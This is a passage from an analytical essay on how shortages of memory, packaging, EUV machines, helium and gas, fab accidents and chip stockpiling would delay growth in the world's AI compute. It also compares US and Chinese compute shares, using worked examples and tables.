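The delay would exceed the lag only if research stopped for longer than chip production. If all algorithmic progress stopped for three years in the worked example, the delay would be 2.6 years, compared with a compute lag of about two years. Attacks on data centers could stop research for that long, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers such attacks likely if governments came to see AI as decisive during the war. A global nuclear war or a political decision to halt AI development could also do so, but a war confined to Taiwan and the seas around it probably wouldn't.

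## Shortages of memory, packaging, lithography and materials

A war over Taiwan would stop several steps of chipmaking at once. Other disruptions usually start with a single input, such as memory or an industrial gas. Their effect on AI depends mostly on how much of that input the industry has to spare.

### The smallest input sets output

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so chipmakers can finish only as many chips as the scarcest of the three allows:

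AI chip output = the smallest of logic, packaging and memory

Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has enough logic (processor) wafers for 120 finished chips, enough packaging for 100 and enough memory for 105. Packaging then limits output to 100 chips.

| Loss | Logic | Packaging | Memory | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 105 | 100 | |
| 15% of memory | 120 | 100 | 89 | 89 | −11% |
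| 15% of logic | 102 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 0% |
| 15% of packaging | 120 | 85 | 105 | 85 | −15% |
| 15% of all three | 102 | 85 | 89 | 85 | −15% |
| 40% of logic | 72 | 100 | 105 | 72 | −28% |

A 15% loss of memory cuts output by 11%, because 5 spare units of memory make up part of the loss. A 15% loss of logic does not reduce output. Losing 15% of all three inputs cuts output by 15%. A forecaster who multiplied the three remaining shares together (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) would instead predict a 39% cut.

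If the memory loss lasted a year and the compute stock normally grew 2.2x a year, the stock would end the year about four weeks behind its baseline.

Forecasters should run this calculation by quarter. Suppose 30% of memory production stops for three months, which removes 7.5% of the year's supply. Using annual totals, output falls by 3%. But memory would support only 73.5 units in the disrupted quarter, so output would fall by more than 25% in that quarter and by 7% over the year. The 3% figure is right only if memory makers had stored enough spare memory in the other quarters.

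The limiting input can also change from year to year. If logic capacity grew 1.5x, packaging 2x and memory 1.4x, the industry would have 180 units of logic, 200 of packaging and 147 of memory a year later. Memory would then be the limit, so a 15% loss of memory would cut output by 15%, while a 15% loss of packaging would not reduce output.

The formula is a little too strict, because designers can put less memory on each chip when memory is scarce. Those chips would run large models more slowly, so the industry would recover only part of the lost compute.

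### Memory

The memory dies in HBM are DRAM, the working memory also used in phones, laptops and servers. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory, according to an analysis by the data company GlobalData in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026).

Memory has been scarce throughout 2026. In January, a transcript page from Longport reported that the investment bank Macquarie expected the shortage to cut smartphone sales by 11.6% this year. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that memory makers were serving AI customers almost exclusively and that prices for ordinary memory were soaring. In October, Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise more than 780% from a year earlier, according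 to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Samsung also sells phones and other chips, so memory prices may not explain the whole rise.

High memory prices suggest that memory makers would have trouble replacing a sudden loss of supply. The more ordinary memory production they have already switched to HBM, the less they have left to switch. Prices don't show how short of memory AI developers are, partly because some buyers may be hoarding.

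A memory shortage also frees some logic, because phone makers that can't get memory order fewer processors. In the example, logic might rise from 120 to 130 units while output stayed at 100.

The concentration of memory makers in South Korea is a risk separate from Taiwan. If a conflict or disaster in South Korea stopped two-thirds of HBM production for a year, memory would support only 35 units and AI chip output would fall by 65%. If the compute stock would otherwise grow 2.2x a year, it would end that year almost seven months behind the baseline. This assumes that South Korea's share of HBM is the same as its share of all memory.

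The 2026 memory shortage belongs in the baseline, not with outside shocks such as a fire at a memory fab, because it comes mainly from AI demand growing faster than memory supply.

### Packaging

TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging, and demand has exceeded its capacity for at least a year. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* reports that in October 2025 TSMC's managers described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight and declined to give figures for 2026. Wei's comments in July 2026 showed that packaging was still short.

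These statements support treating packaging as the limit in 2026. But if wafers are nearly as scarce, the example's 20 spare units of logic are generous. They exist only because AI companies could take wafers from phone makers. With 5 spare units instead, a 15% loss of logic would cut output by 11%, the same as for memory.

Forecasters should also measure packaging capacity by area, because AI packages are getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A packaging line that processes the same total area but switches from the five-times to the fourteen-times package would finish about a third as many packages, though each could hold almost three times as much silicon.

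Larger packages make TSMC harder to replace. On TSMC's October earnings call, Wei said he believed no other company could mass-produce packages even at five times. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a rival could take over smaller designs much sooner than the largest ones.

### EUV machines

A shortage of memory or packaging cuts AI chip shipments within a few months. A halt in deliveries of EUV machines would barely affect shipments for about a year, because fabs would keep using the machines they have, and a new machine would take roughly nine months to reach volume production and another four to yield finished chips.

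Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 300 EUV machines and ASML adds 80 a year. If deliveries stop for one year and then resume at the old rate, the gap is widest when they resume and shrinks slowly:

| Years after the halt begins | Machines without the halt | Machines with the halt | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 300 | 21% |
| 2 | 460 | 380 | 17% |
| 3 | 540 | 460 | 15% |
| 5 | 700 | 620 | 11% |

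If EUV machines set the limit on logic capacity, a 21% shortfall would reduce logic from 120 to 95 units in the following year and cut AI chip output by 5%. If logic had no spare capacity by then, AI chip output would fall by the full 21%.

The illustrative fleet grows to about 700 machines, the number Europe 2031 expects by 2031. Europe 2031 builds on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and calculates that those machines could in theory produce chips for 780–870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, or 390–430 GW if half of their capacity went to AI.

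Europe 2031 forecasts that AI compute will grow by about 343 GW over that period, which is 80–88% of what half of EUV capacity could support. Losing more than about a fifth of EUV capacity over those years would therefore force a choice between less AI compute and fewer phone and laptop chips. The forecast is below the theoretical limit partly because memory and packaging also constrain production.

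Losing ASML's support would reduce chip output much sooner than losing its deliveries of new machines, because the machines already in use need spare parts and skilled maintenance. Forecasters should therefore treat a halt in service as a loss of current output. A problem with ASML's newest machines, High-NA EUV, which print finer patterns, would hardly affect TSMC's AI chips this decade, because TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030.

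### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 tested the supply of two other inputs, liquefied natural gas (LNG) for electricity and helium. About a third of the world's helium comes from the Persian Gulf, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut it off.

In April, Epoch AI rated the risk to Asian fabs as low, even allowing for a closure lasting many more months. Gas prices in Asia and Europe had by then risen by about 70%.

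Epoch AI's argument about electricity was mainly about cost. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption, but its power bill was under 3% of revenue, so Epoch AI judged that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. It also cited an estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas prices to almost four times their pre-war level. Even if TSMC's power price rose that much, its bill would be about 12% of 2024 revenue, and its operating profit is more than half of revenue.

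A physical shortage matters more than a high price, though. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan had only 11 days of LNG in reserve, and described the closure in its headline as "days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry". Epoch AI expected the government to ration other businesses before chipmakers, and thought the United States might supply gas if chip production was at risk.

Other forecasts were gloomier. A column in the Taipei Times in March suggested that chip output could take months to recover after an Iranian attack curbed Qatar's helium production. GlobalData argued in April that helium was a bigger immediate threat to chips and AI than oil, and expected memory to suffer most.

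#### What happened by late 2026

The closure lasted long enough to be a fair test. Iran lifted its blockade in June, but its Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In July, Qatar sent no LNG through the strait for more than three weeks after an attack on one of its tankers (gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026)). Ship trackers saw no Qatari cargoes leave in August.

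Traffic has partly recovered since. Qatar exported 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October, compared with nearly 6.2 million in February, according to UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most from Qatar*. In late November, satellite images showed activity at 9 of the 14 production lines at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex (Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026)).

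TSMC's results show no sign of a long interruption. Its third-quarter revenue rose 16% from the previous quarter in dollar terms to $46.7 billion, above its own forecast. Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4%, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to higher shipments of its new 2-nanometer chips. In October, TSMC raised its growth forecast for the year to about 44%.

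Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because a shortage can raise prices and profits while production falls. This is a serious problem with Samsung's results, since memory prices have soared. TSMC's prices would have had to rise very sharply for its revenue to grow as much as it did despite a substantial loss of output. A small loss could still have gone unnoticed, but if the closure cut AI chip production by 2% for nine months, the compute stock would end up only about four days behind its baseline.

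Epoch AI was therefore right about the fabs, and the alarming forecasts were wrong. The closure lasted about as long as Epoch's analysis had assumed, though one success doesn't prove that its method would work for every disruption.

#### Why helium didn't stop the fabs

Taiwan looked badly exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which include helium, in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, and there is no affordable substitute. At Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, 40–50% of the machines need it.

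Wang (2026) found in customs data that by July the United States had become the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). US helium exports have risen 70% since the war began, and spot prices have tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Chipmakers could buy what they needed because they use only a small part of the world's helium, a fifth according to CBS News and 24% according to Epoch AI. If a third of supply disappears and fabs buy as much as before, the amount left for everyone else falls from 76–80% of the original supply to 43–47%, a cut of a little over 40%. A University of Chicago laboratory faced a similar cut when its supplier offered it half of the previous year's amount.

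By the same reasoning, chipmakers can keep their full supply of any input, at a higher price, as long as their share of its normal use is no larger than the share of supply that survives the disruption. CoWoS packaging doesn't meet this condition, because AI chip designers already take over 90% of it.

The helium shortage affected some chipmakers. One of Polar's three suppliers rationed its supply. But in November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plants shutting down. SK Hynix said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected, though it had an incentive to reassure customers.

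The shortage hasn't ended, and Asian fabs have replaced one concentrated source of helium with another, because most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming. A consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thinks the shortage would end almost immediately if the strait reopened. That may be too hopeful, because Qatar expects repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years. However, the Iranian strikes disabled only 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, according to Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar's Future* (2026), so much of the helium could probably return before the repairs are finished. The extent of the damage to the helium equipment isn't public.

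Gas supply adjusted too. The closure initially cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply, but the International Energy Agency expects supply to fall by only 3% in 2026. The loss of Qatar's exports alone would have reduced the year's total by more than a tenth, so exporters elsewhere must have produced much more. Prices were still surging in September, and the energy consultancy Rystad warned of another increase this winter.

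#### Limits of the comparison

The closure is a poor guide to a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off every supplier at once. In 2026 ships could still reach the island, so Taiwan could replace Qatari helium and gas with supplies from other countries. Liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its shipping containers, according to VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026), so shipping extra supplies before a blockade would help for only a limited time.

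Epoch AI expected the closure to harm data centers more than fabs. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and can earn over $15,000 in rent, so owners would keep existing data centers running. But higher power costs could lead companies to cancel some planned ones in Europe and Asia. Much of the resulting loss would be temporary if companies built in the United States instead. In the smallest-input model, data center space is an input because a finished chip adds nothing to the compute stock until someone installs it.

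### Fires, storms and power cuts

Accidents at fabs happen every few years and usually stop one site for days or weeks. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) lists the losses from several recent accidents.

| Event | Loss to the chipmaker | Wafers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut at a TSMC fab making older chips | $28–35 million | 30,000–40,000 |
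| Winter storm at Samsung's Texas fab | $286–357 million | About 71,000 |
| Winter storm at NXP's Texas fab | About $100 million | Not given |
| Fire at a Renesas fab in Japan | $171 million | Not given |
| Fire at an Asahi Kasei fab | $100 million | Not given |

The number of wafers lost is a better measure of a supply disruption than the dollar loss. The storm cost Samsung about ten times as much as the power cut cost TSMC, but it destroyed only about twice as many wafers, because Samsung's were worth more.

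None of these accidents mainly affected AI chips. The four largest AI chip designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. A similar accident that destroyed 35,000 of them, or 9%, would have put the compute stock about three weeks behind its baseline. AI uses far more wafers now, perhaps 1.3 million a year on TSMC's 3-nanometer process alone, so the same accident in 2026 would cause a lag of about a week. There might be no lag if TSMC could replace the lost wafers with ones meant for phones.

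An earthquake is a greater risk than a fire because it can hit several neighboring fabs at once. A forecaster should therefore allow for a larger maximum loss, especially in Taiwan, where the same earthquake could also damage packaging plants.

An accident does more harm when customers can't switch to another product. Kanungo and colleagues modeled a firm selling processors in three sizes and found that it could avoid nearly half the losses from swings in supply and demand by designing its chips more flexibly, for example by building different products from the same smaller parts. The model measures profit for ordinary processors, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI compute. But the result suggests that an AI chip designed to work with memory from any of the three big suppliers would be less exposed to an accident than one that depends on a single supplier.

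### Adding these shocks to a forecast

A forecaster can include shortages by giving each type of shock a yearly probability, a size and a duration. Each simulated run draws shocks at random, reduces the affected inputs, and uses the smallest-input formula to calculate the loss of AI chips. Shocks to EUV deliveries should take effect about a year later.

The baseline growth rate already reflects many small shocks. Epoch AI's latest estimate, that compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year, is for a period that includes most of the Hormuz closure and all of the 2026 memory shortage. A forecaster who uses that rate and then subtracts an average loss for events like these would count them twice. One option is to keep the growth rate and vary each year's production randomly around it, which widens the spread of arrival dates without moving the average much. The model needs separate shocks only for events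 much worse than any in the years used to fit the growth rate.

The examples in the table use the capacities of 120, 100 and 105 and baseline growth of 2.2x a year. Every probability is illustrative. The last column multiplies the probability by the lag.

| Shock | Chance a year | Largest compute lag | Average lag added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of packaging stops for a month | 20% | 4 days | 0.8 days |
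| 30% of memory stops for three months | 5% | 17 days | 0.9 days |
| Gas or helium shortage cuts output 2% for nine months | 5% | 4 days | 0.2 days |
| ASML delivers no EUV machines for a year | 2% | 13 days | 0.3 days |
| Two-thirds of memory stops for a year | 1% | 7 months | 2 days |
| Worked example: 90% of all production stops for two years | 3% | 1.7 years | 19 days |

Together, the first five shocks add about four days of lag per year on average, compared with 19 for the worked example. Almost half of the four days comes from the rarest of the five, the large loss of memory supply. A forecaster with limited time should therefore put more work into estimating the probability of a long stoppage in South Korea than the frequency of fab fires.

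The lags from the smaller shocks would also fade within a year or two, provided production returned to its baseline. The table would understate the damage if shocks happened at the same time. For example, a Gulf war that tied down American forces might encourage China to act against Taiwan. A forecaster who believes this should raise the chance of a Taiwan conflict in runs where a Gulf war happens.

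## Stockpiling chips before an expected disruption

Buyers who expect a disruption can stock up beforehand. Chinese companies stockpiled chips on a large scale before US export controls took effect, and American companies have signed contracts for years of future memory and wafer supply. A reserve shortens the compute lag only if it holds chips that would not otherwise have been running, so a forecaster needs to know where the stored chips came from before adding them to a model.

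### What companies can store

| Item | Who would hold it | How long it stays useful | What it needs to become compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | AI developers, cloud companies, chip designers | A few years | Data center space and power |
| Processor dies, cut or still on the wafer | Chip designers | Years, but for one design | Memory and packaging |
| HBM | Chip designers, memory makers | Years, but for the few chips it fits | Processors and packaging |
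| Helium | Fabs, gas suppliers | About 45 days as a liquid in shipping containers | A working fab |
| Spare parts and chipmaking machines | Fabs, data centers | Years | Skilled staff |

Apart from the helium figure, these times are rough judgments.

Finished chips lose value as newer ones arrive, though more slowly in a shortage. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. Once Rubin chips were plentiful, running stockpiled Blackwell chips would be a poor use of a data center's power.

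Stockpiled memory can also become outdated. Huawei's stored HBM stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, but its newest HBM-based chip needs 24-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to use up the old stacks by making more of its previous chip, the Ascend 910C.

Storing finished chips is also expensive. The owners of a million idle H100s would give up about $14 billion a year in rent, even after subtracting the electricity they saved. They would gain almost nothing, because chips already running in American data centers would survive a war in Taiwan anyway. A company worried about a blockade is better off installing its chips, unless it lacks the space or power.

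Spare parts are different because companies can't always use them immediately. Having enough to repair every broken chip would remove the 0.2 years that chip failures add to the lag in the worked example.

Chipmakers already keep some gas reserves. In March 2026, a Reuters report (*Helium Crisis Fear?*, Deccan Herald) cited a helium supplier's employee as saying that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of helium inventory. Liquid helium keeps for a much shorter time in transit, so the figure probably includes gas in other forms or deliveries the companies had already bought.

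### When a reserve adds compute

If companies install every chip as soon as it is made, the compute stock already includes everything the industry has produced, so setting chips aside means running fewer of them. A reserve avoids this tradeoff only if it leads the industry to make more chips, or if the reserved chips would otherwise have sat unused.

stock at the end of the disruption = chips running at the start + reserve + chips made during the disruption

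The worked example starts with a stock of 1 and adds 0.24 over two years. Suppose there is also a reserve of 0.6, half of the 1.2 the industry would normally make in the first year.

| Case | Running on the first day | In reserve | Stock after two years | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Reserve of extra chips | 1 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.2 |
| Reserve taken from chips already counted | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.7 |

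The extra chips cut the lag by half a year. In the last row, the reserve has no benefit, and running on 0.4 would put developers more than a year behind the baseline before the war starts.

A reserve of 0.6 is also much larger than "half a year's production" suggests. When the stock grows 2.2x a year, the industry makes 0.55 in the year before the conflict, so it would have to more than double its output to build the reserve in that year. Making 10% more chips instead would create a reserve of 0.055 and shorten the lag by about three weeks.

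The benefit also fades after the war. If production restarts at its old pace, the reserve of 0.6 shortens the lag by about 0.3 years one year after the fabs reopen, and by less than 0.1 years after three. The reserve therefore shortens delays most for capabilities that are already close. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a capability that needs 10 times the effective compute arrives 0.7 years late without the reserve and about 0.35 years late with it. For one that needs 100 times, the reserve cuts the delay only from 0.8 to 0.7 years.

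The forecaster should count only the finished chips that a reserve of parts could yield. If American companies held enough processor dies for 0.3 of compute, but packaging plants outside Taiwan could finish only 0.05 a year, the reserve would add 0.1 over two years and shorten the lag by about five weeks.

### Chinese purchases before export controls

The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that Chinese companies had 790,000 A800 and H800 chips bought before the 2023 US ban. Nvidia had modified these chips for the Chinese market, and the buyers included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. AI chips were scarce in 2023, so other customers would probably have bought most of these if Chinese companies hadn't. The purchases moved compute to China without adding much to the world's stock.

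Huawei also built up a large reserve of unfinished chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that it obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, in violation of US export controls. TrendForce reports a lower CSIS figure of over 2 million, based on industry sources. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each.

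Memory purchases were the most concentrated. Huawei, Baidu and others were buying extra HBM from Samsung in August 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. The US government announced controls on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped China 7 million stacks that month, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

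Epoch AI's estimate of how long this memory lasted is simple enough to follow:

- 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, with 80% going to Huawei, come to about 166 million gigabytes.
- Huawei used about 122 million of those for its production in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for a fifth of chips failing in packaging.
- The remaining 44 million or so would support about 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs.

Smuggled memory extended the supply further, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of it in 2026. On that assumption, a reserve that Huawei mostly bought in 2024 will have lasted about two years.

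Much of this reserve probably added to the world's compute. Samsung had failed to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues, so its memory had few other buyers. TSMC made the dies on an older 7-nanometer process, which most American AI chips no longer used.

The reserve also gave Huawei time to find alternatives. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 because CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would make only about 2 million HBM stacks. Epoch AI now estimates that production will rise from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. Half of the 1.5 million are a new model that seems to use ordinary memory, which is slower but easier to get. A forecaster who assumes that output collapses once a reserve runs out may overstate the loss, though each redesigned chip may also be less capable.

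Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. When the United States restricts exports of this equipment, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies using this gap to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT bought years' worth in 2024 because it expected to be added to a US blacklist, but it never was. No public total exists for these purchases, so a forecaster can't convert them into H100e.

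### Advance purchases by American companies

The largest American purchases are promises to buy future output. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen about 80-fold since January 2023. The figures up to January 2026 come from Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, a Swedish business report. The later figures come from Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

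| End of | Nvidia's commitments to suppliers |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | $4.9 billion |
| January 2024 | $16.1 billion |
| January 2025 | $30.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Realtid notes that the July figure uses a somewhat wider definition, which may explain part of the 2026 increase. Nvidia attributes the last two increases mainly to memory. The commitments normally cover wafers and advanced packaging at TSMC as well as HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of the $390 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2028.

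These contracts aren't a reserve, because a war would stop TSMC from filling its part and the memory would be of little use without processors. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026, less than the roughly $24 billion cost of the goods it sold in the quarter to July.

#### Hoarding or ordinary shortage buying

Companies also order early in a normal shortage. Stockpiling for a cutoff usually clusters before a known or feared date and makes inventories grow faster than sales. In a shortage, buyers sign longer contracts but use the parts as they arrive. Samsung's December 2024 shipments to China fit the stockpiling pattern, while Nvidia's commitments fit the shortage pattern.

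Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that supply would allow about 70% growth the next year and that demand was "much greater". The company expects memory to stay scarce through the end of fiscal 2028, according to CIO Dive. Huang also said in May that Nvidia planned to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, up from $10–15 billion five years earlier (The Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event*). A company preparing to lose its Taiwanese suppliers would be unlikely to increase its spending there so much.

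*Acer cautiously stocks inventory* (Kao, 2026) reports that Acer keeps extra memory, processors and batteries to soften the effect of rising prices. In Ars Technica's *Taiwan says Trump can’t pressure it*, an industry lobbyist described American technology companies scrambling to stock up before expected chip tariffs. Both kinds of buying build inventories, but neither is evidence that buyers expect a war.

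The best evidence of general chip stockpiles dates back to 2022. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential industry report from that year, which found that many of the largest US technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months without Taiwan. But AI developers need new AI chips to grow, and a few months' supply of ordinary chips wouldn't provide them.

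For a conflict in the next year or two, zero is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for the reserve of finished AI chips outside China, and perhaps 0.05 is a high one. Chips that have been sold but not yet installed aren't a reserve if the forecaster already counts them in the stock.

### How expecting a disruption changes the baseline

Fear of a disruption can change chip sales, prices and investment years before anything happens, or even if nothing does.

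Early orders can make growth look faster than it is. If they led the industry to make enough extra chips in one year to leave the stock 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, a forecaster would measure growth of 2.31x instead of 2.2x. Extending that rate for five years would overstate total growth by 28%, and sales might dip in the meantime as buyers used up their stockpiles.

If the factories were already at full capacity, early orders would raise prices instead. The world would make the same number of chips, and the highest bidders would get them. Forecasts that convert spending into compute at the old price would then be too high, because the same budget buys 9% fewer chips after a 10% price rise. Fear of disruption can also raise the price of inputs. In June 2026, the Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso announced that it would raise helium prices by more than 30% on average, partly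 because of geopolitical risk in the Middle East (DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026)).

The largest effect would come from companies building fewer fabs in Taiwan, but there is little sign of this so far. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, when warnings about a Chinese attack were common, but Stratechery attributes the company's caution to doubts about demand. In January 2026, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Since then, TSMC has raised its spending and kept building fabs in Taiwan.

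Fear of war has had a clearer effect in the United States, where the government has cited it in pressing companies to build chip plants there. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that TSMC agreed under this pressure to add four more Arizona plants by 2028. Even with these plants and the other projects under way, the United States would make only about 10% of the world's chips by 2030.

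Moving fabs delays chip production in peacetime, because a fab in Arizona takes about three years longer to open than one in Taiwan. If a tenth of the world's new production arrived that much later, the compute stock would gradually approach 10% below its baseline, putting it up to seven weeks behind.

In a war, the same fabs would help more than a modest reserve. In the worked example, an extra tenth of production outside Taiwan would add 0.12 a year and cut the lag after two years from 1.7 to 1.5 years. The fabs would keep adding chips if the war lasted longer, while a reserve would run out.

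A forecaster shouldn't subtract these peacetime costs from measured growth, because the measurements already include the effects of fear up to now. The forecast needs an adjustment only if the forecaster expects the fear to grow, for example in runs where China steps up its military pressure for several years before a conflict.

### Government reserves

Several proposals would have governments stockpile chips as they do oil. In *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* (2022), Nadaner called for adding semiconductors to US strategic reserves. The version in The National Interest cited a Commerce Department survey in which American manufacturers had about five days' supply of chips, down from about forty days three years earlier. In *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*, Newkirk (2025) proposed a shared design standard and a buyers' group to create a Strategic Microelectronics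 Reserve. "Foundational" usually means older, simpler chips, so such a reserve would be more useful to carmakers than to AI developers.

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that American industries use far too many kinds of chips to stockpile them like oil, though it sees some promise in a smaller "smart" reserve. This objection is weaker for AI, which relies mostly on a few chip models. The bigger obstacles to stockpiling AI chips are their cost and scarcity.

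About 25 million H100e were probably running in mid-2026, so a reserve 0.6 times that size would be about 15 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100e. The reserve would take nearly eight months of that output, or about 3.8 million chips. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for an older Blackwell model, they would cost more than $150 billion. While chips are scarce, almost all of them would come from buyers who would have installed them immediately.

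A government could avoid this by ordering chips several years ahead and committing to pay even if it no longer wanted them. TSMC limits its investment because it would bear the losses if demand disappeared, and a guaranteed order would shift part of that risk to the government. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the extra chips would arrive only after that. The government would do better to lease them to data centers, with a right to reclaim them in an emergency, than to lock them away.

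Reserves of gases and spare parts are much cheaper than reserves of chips and don't take compute away from anyone. DIGITIMES reports that China is moving to build a helium reserve. Helium only keeps a working fab running, so it would help in a Gulf war or a short blockade but not after an invasion that closed the fabs.

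## Whether rival companies and countries would be hit unevenly

An AI timeline usually forecasts when anyone in the world will first build a given kind of AI. If a war delayed American developers by four years and Chinese developers by one, a Chinese company might get there first, and the world's delay would then be less than four years. A single projection of the world's compute can't show this, so the forecaster needs separate projections for the United States and China, and sometimes for individual companies.

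### Who has the chips now

China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts of power and about 5% measured in H100e, according to Europe 2031, which uses Epoch AI's data on who owns chips. The shares differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation, and they imply that Chinese-owned compute needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as compute elsewhere. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. A compute model should use the H100e share.

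| Measure | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 11% | Chips that Chinese companies own, by electricity use |
| H100e by owner | Just over 5% | The same chips by computing power, without smuggled ones |
| H100e by owner, with smuggled chips | About 8% | Adds 660,000 H100e |
| H100e by location | About 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |

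The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and applies to the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* research page and ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. The third row adds that median to 5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

None of these rows includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

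*China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's. That is consistent with China having a 5% share when compute is counted by who owns it. Counted by location, the ratio is only about seven.

### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of 1–2% of American output, which Feith cites in a text published by the Hudson Institute. Alibaba, Baidu and others also make AI chips, so China's total is somewhat higher than Huawei's.

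Some of this production depends on foreign memory. 80,000 Hours reports that about 16% of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another half use ordinary memory, which Chinese companies can supply. The remaining third, about 510,000 out of 1.5 million chips, need smuggled memory or the last of Huawei's stockpile. Without that memory, Huawei would have made roughly 500,000 H100e, about 2% of Nvidia's output.

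CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names memory and lithography equipment as the main bottlenecks. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy EUV lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process or worse until at least the end of the decade.

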